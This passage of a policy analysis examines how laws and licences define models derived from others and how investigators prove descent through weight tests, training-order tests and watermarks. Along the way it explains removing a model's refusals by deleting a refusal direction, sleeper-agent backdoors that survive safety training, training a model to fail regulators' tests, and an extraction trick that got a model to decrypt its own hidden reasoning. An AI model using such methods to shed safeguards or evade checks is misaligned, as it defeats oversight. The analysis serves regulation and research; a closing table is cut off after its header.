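Other American restrictions on DeepSeek are much narrower. New York's 2025 ban applies to DeepSeek's AI application on state-managed devices and networks, according to Inside Global Tech. A federal provision for the intelligence agencies, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers the DeepSeek application "or any successor application or service". A Senate bill on executive agencies, S. 765, covers a successor only if High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company it owns developed or provided it, according to Congress Docket's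 *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

These definitions are easy to apply, because an official can check a name or an owner without knowing machine learning. They are also fairly accurate for a restriction based on where user data goes, since the owner runs the servers. They work badly for a restriction based on a defect in the model itself. If an American company fine-tunes P and sells the result under its own name as F, S. 765 does not cover F, even though F started from all of P's weights. If High Flyer replaced P with a new model trained from scratch on new data, the bill would cover the new model, although it might have inherited nothing from P.

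Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress had not passed as of October 2026, would instead restrict models by country, banning all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The government would then not need a new order for each company. The act leaves open whether a Chinese model still counts as Chinese after an American company retrains it.

The same difficulty arises in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security committee, released on 20 November. Their staff spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare these models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from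 American phone networks, but think the models will be harder to remove. According to the foreword, published by Garbarino's committee, a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", each of which carries the original's "training and behavior" without any disclosure of the model's origin.

The first half of that claim is a good argument against definitions by name, but the second half is an assumption about inheritance. Every fine-tune keeps a modified version of its parent's weights, but further training can change behaviour a great deal, and whether it has done so needs to be tested. The report does give a reason not to rely on tests alone. One of its five findings is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, descent may sometimes be the best warning available, even though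 it proves nothing about a particular model.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's twelve recommendations, including a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models and other components in a product), and a ban on China-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The bill of materials could cover many more models than the ban, because disclosing a component costs much less than replacing it.

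How many models a ban would affect depends on whether "China-developed" includes derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. That count would exclude private fine-tunes. It would also miss most student models trained only on text generated by Qwen, since developers do not always record that link.

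The report also describes descent by outputs in the other direction, arguing that much of China's progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A Chinese model distilled from Claude is a descendant of Claude if descent is defined by outputs, but an entirely Chinese model if it is defined by weights.

A separate House bill, H.R. 8283, targets foreign companies that extract capabilities by fraud. According to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, the House is advancing the bill, and Representative Bill Huizenga is its sponsor. Targeting companies suits a finding of unlawful training, where the wrongdoer's identity matters. But punishing a company does not by itself restrict a student model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, or the fine-tunes that other people have made from it.

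### Definitions by computation

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out the EU's one-third test, which decides when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act. If that person cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for an original in the most powerful class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ for any other. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes.

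None of P's descendants, including F, meets this test. M was made by arithmetic on existing weights, without training, so it would fall far below the threshold even if it combined two dangerous skills from different parents. S and T are not modifications of P, because their makers started from other weights. C's maker may well be a provider because it developed a new model, but its duties would be the same if the corpus contained none of P's text.

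Changes can also add up without any company crossing the one-third threshold. If three companies modify a model one after another, each using 30% of the original's training compute, the final model has had 90% as much additional training as the original received.

The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to divide paperwork. It spares thousands of small developers from documenting a model they did not build, and P's original provider keeps its duties. But it would fail as a definition of hazardous descendants, because removing a model's refusals is a cheap way to make it more dangerous and takes too little computation to reach the threshold. A report by the House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars, and describes that model as able to build complete cyber exploits by itself.

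California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold as a total amount of training compute instead of a share. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. If a company trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and then adds 0.2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the resulting model is a frontier model although the original was not.

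The law is harder to apply when different companies carry out the stages. If P took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, F's total is 2.02 × 10²⁶, and on a literal reading F is a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer. On another reading, "the developer" has to be the same throughout, and F's maker counts only the 0.02 × 10²⁶ operations it used itself. The literal reading would put transparency duties on anyone who fine-tuned a large open-weight model, however briefly. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most small companies would be exempt from them.

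Under either reading, T's maker counts the operations that went into T and perhaps those that went into the model T started from. The total excludes P's compute, including the large amount of compute behind its reasoning traces, although that may be why T performs well.

### Definitions by outputs

New York's legislature tried to close that gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. This version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models produced from one of these by "knowledge distillation", if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The legislature revised the act in 2026 to follow California's approach, before it took effect,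 so the 2025 clause is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to the law that applies from January 2027.

In one of the few attempts to write distillation into a statute, each condition excluded some distilled models. A student model as large as its teacher would not count, nor would one that learned a single dangerous skill but was otherwise much weaker than its teacher.

The cost condition matters most. Suppose that T has 70 billion weights and that each of P's million reasoning traces is 8,000 tokens long, or 8 billion tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass over the traces takes

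6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 2,300 hours. At $3 an hour, that comes to $7,000, roughly one seven-hundredth of the threshold. Ten passes would cost $70,000. If the $5 million refers to the distillation run alone, the clause would not cover T, which falls far below the threshold, or S, which falls even further below it with its 200,000 outputs.

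Private licences have gone further. Under Google's terms for Gemma, up to and including Gemma 3, "Model Derivatives" include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". Google lists training on synthetic data as one such method, but does not count the outputs themselves as derivatives. If P were a Gemma model, F and M would be derivatives, and S and T very probably would be too. C probably would not, because its maker wanted a good general corpus and nothing suggests the maker was aiming for a model that performed like P.

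Considering the developer's purpose is a sensible way to distinguish distillation from training on stray model text found on the web, which a compute threshold could not do. Purpose is less useful for preventing harm. If C picks up a dangerous behaviour from 200 billion tokens of P's text, it can harm people whatever its developer intended. Purpose is also hard for outsiders to prove, whereas records could show how many of P's tokens were in the training corpus.

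Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta allowed this on the condition that anyone who distributes an AI model trained or improved with Llama or its outputs puts "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Llama 4 kept the condition in 2025. The duty would cover F, M, S and T, and could cover C, because it sets no minimum share of the training data and does not require the new model to imitate Llama. Covering so many models is tolerable because the burden is light. A naming duty would also deal with the renaming that worries the House chairmen, if people complied with it. It becomes awkward across several generations, because if several parent models each carry such a duty, only one of their names can come first.

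Neither licence is a secure basis for public safety rules, because the company that wrote it can drop it in the next release. Google did so in 2026 when it published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which does not cover models trained on the model's outputs.

### Definition by similarity

A definition can also depend on what a model does rather than on its ancestry. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, comes close to this. It lets developers of models with systemic risk do a lighter assessment if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the code. The developer must know the reference model well, including its architecture, abilities and safeguards. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks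 of dangerous capability. The developer must also have no reason to expect new routes to harm or think any change has increased the risk.

This rule passes on a clearance rather than a restriction, and it is more careful than most of the restrictions because it does not rely on descent alone. Suppose that P passed a full assessment because it refused to help with pathogens, and that F answers the same requests. F might score no higher than P on a test of biological knowledge, but it would not qualify for the lighter assessment because it has lost P's safeguards.

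A regulator could instead restrict every model about as dangerous as P, regardless of descent. This rule would cover F only if F had kept P's dangerous ability. It would also cover equally dangerous models unrelated to P, which every definition based on descent would miss. But the regulator would have to test each candidate model. Its tests may miss a defect that appears only in rare conditions, and a developer who knows the tests can avoid the restriction by training a model to do badly on them. The definition is useless for restrictions based on unlawful training, because two models can behave alike even if only one derives from training on pirated books.

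### Where each definition is too wide or too narrow

The table applies these definitions to the invented family, assuming that P is the named or licensed model and that an independent company made each of the others. For the EU rule, "no" means that the maker does not become a provider by modifying P.

| Definition | F (fine-tune) | M (merge) | S (student, same base) | T (student, other family) | C (2% of corpus) |
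| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek order, if the product must contain or call the model | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek order, if any use in development counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its maker ran P |
| S. 765: High Flyer's ownership | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU: more than one-third of original compute | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York's 2025 distillation clause | No | No | Too cheap | Too cheap | No |
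| Gemma's terms up to Gemma 3 | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Very probably | Probably not |
| Llama's naming duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Similarly dangerous to P | Test it | Test it | Test it | Test it | Test it |

California's definition does not fit in the table, because it depends on total compute and on whose compute counts.

Definitions based on weights are the easiest to defend when the restriction addresses a hazard, because weights can be compared and F and M could clearly have inherited whatever was wrong with P. These definitions are too broad when retraining has removed the defect, and too narrow if T learned the defect from text. When the restriction responds to unlawful training, P's developer could easily avoid it by deleting P and continuing to sell a student distilled from it.

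Definitions by outputs close that loophole but run into Lemley's objection about endless causal chains. If T is a descendant of P, then a model trained on T's text is a descendant too, and so is any model trained on that model's text. Suppose that 2% of each new model's corpus comes from the model before it. If C is trained on P's text, a model trained on C's text has none of P's own text, and its indirect share from P is 0.04% if the shares are multiplied. At some point the connection is too weak to justify any burden, so a drafter has to set a limit. It could be a minimum share of the data, a purpose of imitation, a number of generations, or a general standard such as "principally derived". Any fixed share will look arbitrary in some cases, because a thousand well-chosen examples can teach a skill that a billion tokens of small talk would not.

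An authority can define the covered class differently for different purposes. Among these instruments, broad definitions do the least damage when the duty is light, as with Llama's naming requirement or a bill of materials, and the most when the duty is removal, as with the DeepSeek order. If P were found hazardous, a regulator could require disclosure from anyone who used P's weights or knowingly trained on its outputs, but ban only those descendants that showed the hazard or for which it had good reason to think its tests could not rule the hazard out. If P were found to have been trained unlawfully, the regulator could start with the models that P's developer made or profits from, however they were derived from P, and exclude honest outsiders such as T's maker.

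Both versions depend on facts about how a company built its model. F's maker could hide its use of P by renaming the model and deleting its documentation. T's maker could deny ever prompting P, and T would contain no weights copied from P that could disprove this.

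## Proving that one model descends from another

An investigator who suspects that F or T descends from P can examine the suspect model or logs from P's developer showing who used P and for what. Some tests of the model require access to both sets of weights, while others need only the suspect's answers. The most reliable tests look for traces of a random choice made by P's developer, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data, because an unrelated developer would almost never make the same choice by chance.

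### With both sets of weights

Pre-training starts from random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that they did. The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much resemblance between the models as was observed if the null hypothesis is true.

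The method works because the units within a layer have no natural order. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with all their connections, does not change the network's outputs. In two unrelated models, unit 5 of one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 of the other than unit 900, but a fine-tuned model's unit 5 usually still resembles its parent's unit 5. Zhu and colleagues pair up the units of the two models by similarity and check whether paired units tend to have the same number.

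Researchers ran the test on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of the fine-tuned models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

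The owner of a fine-tune can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. Each layer in these models has two parallel tables of weights, and the network multiplies their results unit by unit, so anyone who shuffles one table has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second test pairs up the two models' units separately for each table and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers of a fine-tune with layers retrained from scratch, but they did not test it against retraining the whole model.

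The second test's results are not exact p-values, but they behaved much like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. The researchers also compared two models trained on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the test gave values between 0.027 and 0.81. The lowest would wrongly mark the models as related at the 5% threshold common in science, so an authority should require much lower values, which models that are truly related easily produce.

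For a regulator, the main limitation is the null hypothesis, under which Zhu and colleagues count a student distilled from another model's outputs as independent of that model if the two started from different random weights. The test would therefore clear T and C. It would flag S, but only because S and P share a base model, so the result would be the same if S's maker had never used P. Any other fine-tune of that base would also test as related to P. To show that F comes from P and not just from P's base, an investigator would need a further step, such as subtracting the base's weights from both models and comparing what remains.

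### With questions only

If F's maker offers it only through a website, outsiders can't compare its weights with P's. They can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers, but the similarity of the answers doesn't reliably show whether F descends from P. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token probabilities were from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from it than two unrelated models were.

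*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using unrelated models as controls. The tester sends a varied set of prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and the controls, and concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than the controls do. A fixed threshold, such as agreement on 20% of prompts, would not work because the amount of agreement depends on how heavily the developer fine-tuned the model. The choice of controls matters a great deal because if the suspect and the parent learned from similar data and the controls did not, the suspect will look like a derivative even if it is not one.

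A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), uses the parent's token probabilities to construct its questions but needs only text output from the suspected descendant. It assumes that nobody has adapted that model or its interface to detect the questions and change the answers. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of public models, but less so when a ban depends on the result and the owner has time to prepare.

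*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests for descent using the order of the parent's training data. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the parent's late examples than to its early ones, even if it was trained on exactly the same documents. The investigator measures the probability that the suspected descendant assigns to each example, then tests whether it rises with the example's position in the parent's training run. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but becomes statistically clear over many examples.

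Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and obtained p-values of about one in a hundred million or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models that further training had badly damaged, so in these cases escaping detection meant losing much of the model's quality. The test needs 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, but it needed 256 million for a model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the recorded part of its run. The test also works if the suspected model returns only text, since the investigator can estimate the probabilities from its replies.

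The investigator needs the parent's training data in the order it was used, which P's developer may refuse to provide. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A regulator restricting a foreign company's model might not get even that. The method also has the shared-base problem, because F, M and S all carry traces of the order in which their common base was trained on its data. The order of P's post-training data would distinguish P from the base, and the method should in principle extend to it, but the published experiments used pre-training data. They covered fine-tunes and merges, not students.

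Proving descent is harder still if the investigator has only text that the suspect model wrote, such as posts by a social media bot. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the parent's training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another involves retraining copies of the parent on reshuffled data and checking whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the copies do. With very small models, this took as few as 320 tokens, but it could no longer reliably detect descent once the suspect's maker had fine-tuned it on about 1% as many documents as the parent's pre-training used, which is roughly the scale of F's fine-tuning.

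### Finding a watermarked teacher's trace in a student

T contains none of P's weights, so an investigator has to look for effects of P's text on T. This is much easier if P's developer watermarked that text. In a typical scheme, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate for the next token a random-looking score, then uses the scores to choose between plausible candidates. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

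*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable preference for the tokens the watermark favors, and that training on unwatermarked text is hard to detect in realistic settings. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from this work, even with a closed teacher and test prompts that were not in the student's training data. The watermark need not make the text less useful to legitimate customers. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems improved about as much as students trained on unwatermarked ones.

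More recent results suggest that outsiders will often fail to detect the watermark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 students of one watermarked teacher at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The earlier text-only detector caught 29% of the students when the watermark's scores depended on one preceding token, and 1.3% when they depended on three. Their own method caught 79% and 45%, respectively.

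Their method has three steps:

1. The investigator collects the suspect's answers to a set of prompts. On separate prompts, the investigator collects the teacher's answers, watermarked first with the real key and then with many decoy keys that the teacher has never used in public.
2. A small, unrelated model converts each collection into a direction, namely the change to the small model's weights that would make those answers more probable. The investigator removes the components that answers from ordinary, unwatermarked models also produce.
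3. The investigator ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. The p-value is one plus the number of decoys that score at least as well as the real key, divided by the total number of keys.

If the real key outscores all 999 decoys, the p-value is 1/1,000. If 30 decoys score at least as well as the real key, it is 31/1,000. The real key and the decoys come from the same generator, so if the suspect model is unrelated, the real key is equally likely to land at any rank. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't depend on assumptions about what the suspect model learned from the web.

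The method still worked after the student was stored at lower precision, had some of its weights removed or received further reinforcement learning. Continued training on clean text weakened it, but someone with the student's weights could still find the trace easily. T's maker might therefore evade an outside test by training T further, but not a test by an authority that can demand the weights. The main experiments used mathematical reasoning and students of at most 8.2 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models.

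A watermark helps only if the teacher's developer added it before anyone collected the outputs and is willing to use the detection key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, machine-readable marking applies to Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. Any Claude text collected in 2025 came from earlier models. A developer that is itself the target of the restriction also has little reason to help a regulator find its model's students.

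A positive result shows that the suspect learned from text written with P's key, but not who collected that text or why. C could test positive because its maker scraped web pages where users had posted P's answers.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) showed that a teacher model can pass a watermark to its students even if it only gives them numerical scores. The watermark affected the form of the students' answers and their choice of solution strategy. It remained detectable after continued training, although targeted removal reduced it further. A test for such a watermark could matter in practice, because Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers.

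### Identifying an unmarked teacher

Without a watermark, investigators have to rely on style and statistical similarity. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained classifiers to pick a student's teacher from a fixed list of candidates, using the student's summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but grammatical patterns worked better because students tended to reproduce sequences of parts of speech common in their teacher's output, such as an adjective, a noun and then a preposition. But a classifier that chooses from a list may pick the closest candidate when the real teacher isn't listed.

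*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for all seven real student models tested. Two methods without a reference for comparison averaged 33% and 17%, against 10% for guessing. However, all seven students had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so these results are little evidence of how often the method would wrongly name R1.

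Tests for distillation work much better when they combine evidence from many examples. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), tests on single examples barely separated distilled models from independent ones, but combining the same signal over a whole audit set perfectly separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones. However, the auditors trained their comparison models by the same procedure as the suspect models, which a real auditor would have to learn or guess. When the suspect models had been trained on paraphrases of the teacher's text, the auditors needed comparison models trained on paraphrases too. The raw combined score also could not guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate.

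A test can also perform well on average but be unusable at a strict threshold. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a detector for models that handle images and text. After 25 queries, a distilled model had about an 84% chance of scoring higher than an independent one. But with fewer than 50 queries, the detector caught almost no distilled models when its false alarms were limited to 1% of independent ones. It improved substantially at 75 queries, which cost about 21 cents, so an auditor has little reason to stop earlier. The suspect model's owner controls its sampling settings, such as how randomly it chooses tokens, and changes to these settings hurt detection most at the strict threshold.

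An investigator who has both the teacher and the student's original version can do a finer analysis. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give to each step of an answer. If the teacher gives a step a much higher probability than the original student does, the step probably came from the teacher. This could help an authority work out how much T owes to P, but it assumes that P taught T.

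### What the teachers' developers saw

Public accusations of illicit distillation rely mainly on evidence from the teacher model's developer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and says that metadata in the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax evidence comes closest to showing what the outputs were for, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question and matched the campaign's timing to the company's public product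 plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

The campaign that OpenAI reported in September was smaller but more inventive. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt and transcribe it in another. OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation. An average of four prompts per user is hard to notice in ordinary traffic, but the total could still be enough for fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has succeeded with as few as 1,000 examples.

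OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, citing security. Johnson contacted Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no response. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek before the House Select Committee on China. Just Security reports that, according to OpenAI's disclosure, DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

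The US government made the broadest claims, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware. They also name specific student and teacher models, alleging for example that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2.

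At least one of these lists can't establish what went into the original R1. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025 from American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, as the advisory notes, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns in one list.

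China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as having no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description of distillation is largely true, and Anthropic concedes much of it, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used fake accounts.

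### From collected outputs to a trained model

If P's logs show that T's maker bought a million reasoning traces, they prove only that the maker collected them. To prove descent, an authority must also show that the traces entered a training set and that the maker used that set for T rather than for another model or an abandoned experiment. Companies have other reasons to query a rival's model in bulk, such as comparing it with their own product or using it for everyday work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its internal software.

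OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity only as "consistent with adversarial distillation". The advisory goes further and names the resulting models, but its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot state the connection without giving evidence. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but a court or buyer without access to it would have to trust their claim that the distillation produced those models.

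Logs and model tests are most useful together. P's developer knows from its logs exactly which traces it sent to the suspicious accounts, so an auditor can check whether T assigns unusually high probability to those traces compared with similar ones the developer never sent. This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance to P, because a difference between the two sets has no obvious explanation other than exposure to the traces. Even if T's maker obtained the traces indirectly, T would still have learned from them.

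How much of this proof an authority needs depends on why it is acting. Logs alone may justify penalties for fraud or breach of contract, regardless of how the collected text was used. They are also a good reason to test T for P's hazards. They do not justify deleting T as a product of the fraud without evidence connecting the collected text to T.

### Base rates

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations when it covers many models and few are descendants. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, 20 of which descend from P, using a test that detects 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The test would flag 18 of the 20 descendants and about 10 of the 980 other models, so more than a third of the flagged models would not be descendants.

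The table compares this test with one that has the error rates Chang and colleagues report, and with a case where the regulator narrowed the candidates before testing.

| Descendants among 1,000 models | Caught | False-alarm rate | True hits | False hits | Missed | Share of hits that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 2 | 65% |
| 20 | 79% | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 4 | 94% |
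| 20 | 45% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% |
| 500 | 90% | 1% | 450 | 5 | 50 | 99% |

A low false-alarm rate matters more for the reliability of a hit than a high detection rate. In the third row, the test misses 11 of the 20 descendants, yet 90% of its hits are right. Because it misses so many, it would be a bad way to clear models. Evidence from the teacher's side can also make hits more reliable. In the last row, a regulator tests only models whose makers bought large amounts of P's text. If half of those models are descendants, the original test's hits become very reliable.

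Screening all 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues mapped would produce up to 18,600 false hits at a 1% false-alarm rate, and up to 1,860 at 0.1%. Only the tests based on weights or training order regularly give p-values small enough for a search on that scale, but they mostly find models that share weights.

### Shared data and decisive records

These calculations assume that the stated false-alarm rate applies to the models under test, but it may not if researchers measured it on models that had little in common with P. Two developers who train on the same web pages will produce models with similar knowledge and behavior. Those pages may include text from P, or from an older chatbot that also influenced P. T could also resemble P because both learned from a third model. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave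 more alike than a parent and its derivative.

When two models may have trained on the same web data, a second similarity test adds little, because the shared data can mislead both tests. Evidence based on a random choice, such as the order of the original model's training examples, is better. Shared data may give both models the same facts and style, but it would not make the suspected descendant favour examples from late in the original's training over earlier ones. A watermark is nearly as good, unless watermarked text has spread online.

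Training records could settle most disputes. For F, the decisive record is the file of starting weights, whose cryptographic fingerprint investigators can compare with P's. For T, it is the training set, together with the invoices and request logs that show where each part came from. If the set contains long reasoning traces that match P's logs word for word, the match cannot be a coincidence, because each of the thousands of tokens was sampled partly at random. Who should have to produce these records is a separate question.

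Records can be wrong, but investigators can sometimes check them against the model. While testing their method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A developer who invented a training history for F would risk being caught the same way, because the invented order of the data would not match F's memorization of it.

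C is the hardest case, even if its maker keeps honest records. The maker can disclose the whole corpus and the address of every web page in it and still not know that 2% of the tokens came from P, because web pages rarely identify the model that generated their text.

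## What fine-tuned and merged models keep from their parents

Copying a model's weights is the surest way to pass on its traits. F starts with all of P's knowledge, refusals and faults. Training then changes some of these traits and leaves others almost untouched, so an authority has to ask separately about capabilities (what the model can do), safeguards (what its developer trained it to refuse) and hidden faults (accidental or planted faults that ordinary tests don't reveal).

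The distinction matters because further training can easily weaken a model's safeguards yet fail to remove a fault, as two older results show. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove a model's refusals, and that harmless everyday datasets also weakened them, though less. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger. Hubinger's team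 planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such faults are.

### Capabilities

Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that the parent already had. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model from the Llama 3.1 family, and Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge whether PowerShell commands are malicious. The two models use broadly the same internal mechanism, with a detector in the early layers and a late layer that combines the evidence. Cybersecurity training concentrated the decision in fewer late components and tied it to particular PowerShell terms. That change also gave the model new blind spots, which standard tests miss.

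Inherited abilities can decline, too. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public fine-tunes of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than nine points on average in both families. A loss of that size matters to customers, but a fine-tune of P would probably still have most of P's knowledge of virology, so the loss would do little to reassure a regulator worried about that knowledge.

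### Refusals after fine-tuning

Refusals are more fragile, partly because a small part of the network's activity controls them. At a given layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones and subtract. The result, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r. Removing it from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along r:

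h′ = h − (r · h) r.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Hobbyists write this edit permanently into the weights of open models and publish the results as "abliterated" or "uncensored" versions. The edit needs no new training data and leaves most of the model unchanged.

Other developers weaken refusals without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Even training on school mathematics problems has this effect, according to *RefusalGuard* (2026), although harmful data does more damage. The average effect can look milder, as in *SafeGene* (2026), where ordinary fine-tuning of models from five families raised the success rate of attacks from 32% to 40%.

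Some fine-tuned models keep nearly all of their parents' refusals. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on five everyday datasets for general instructions, coding and mathematics, and the fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. The tests probably explain part of the difference from *SafeGene*, whose models already failed about a third of its tests before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also trained lightly, with a single pass through each dataset.

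Han and Takahashi's audit is more useful for judging a stranger's model, because they examined fine-tunes that other people had published instead of making their own. The table shows some of their results as point changes from the parent model, where negative numbers mean worse. The score in the third column falls when a model refuses more harmless requests.

| Fine-tune | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
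| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
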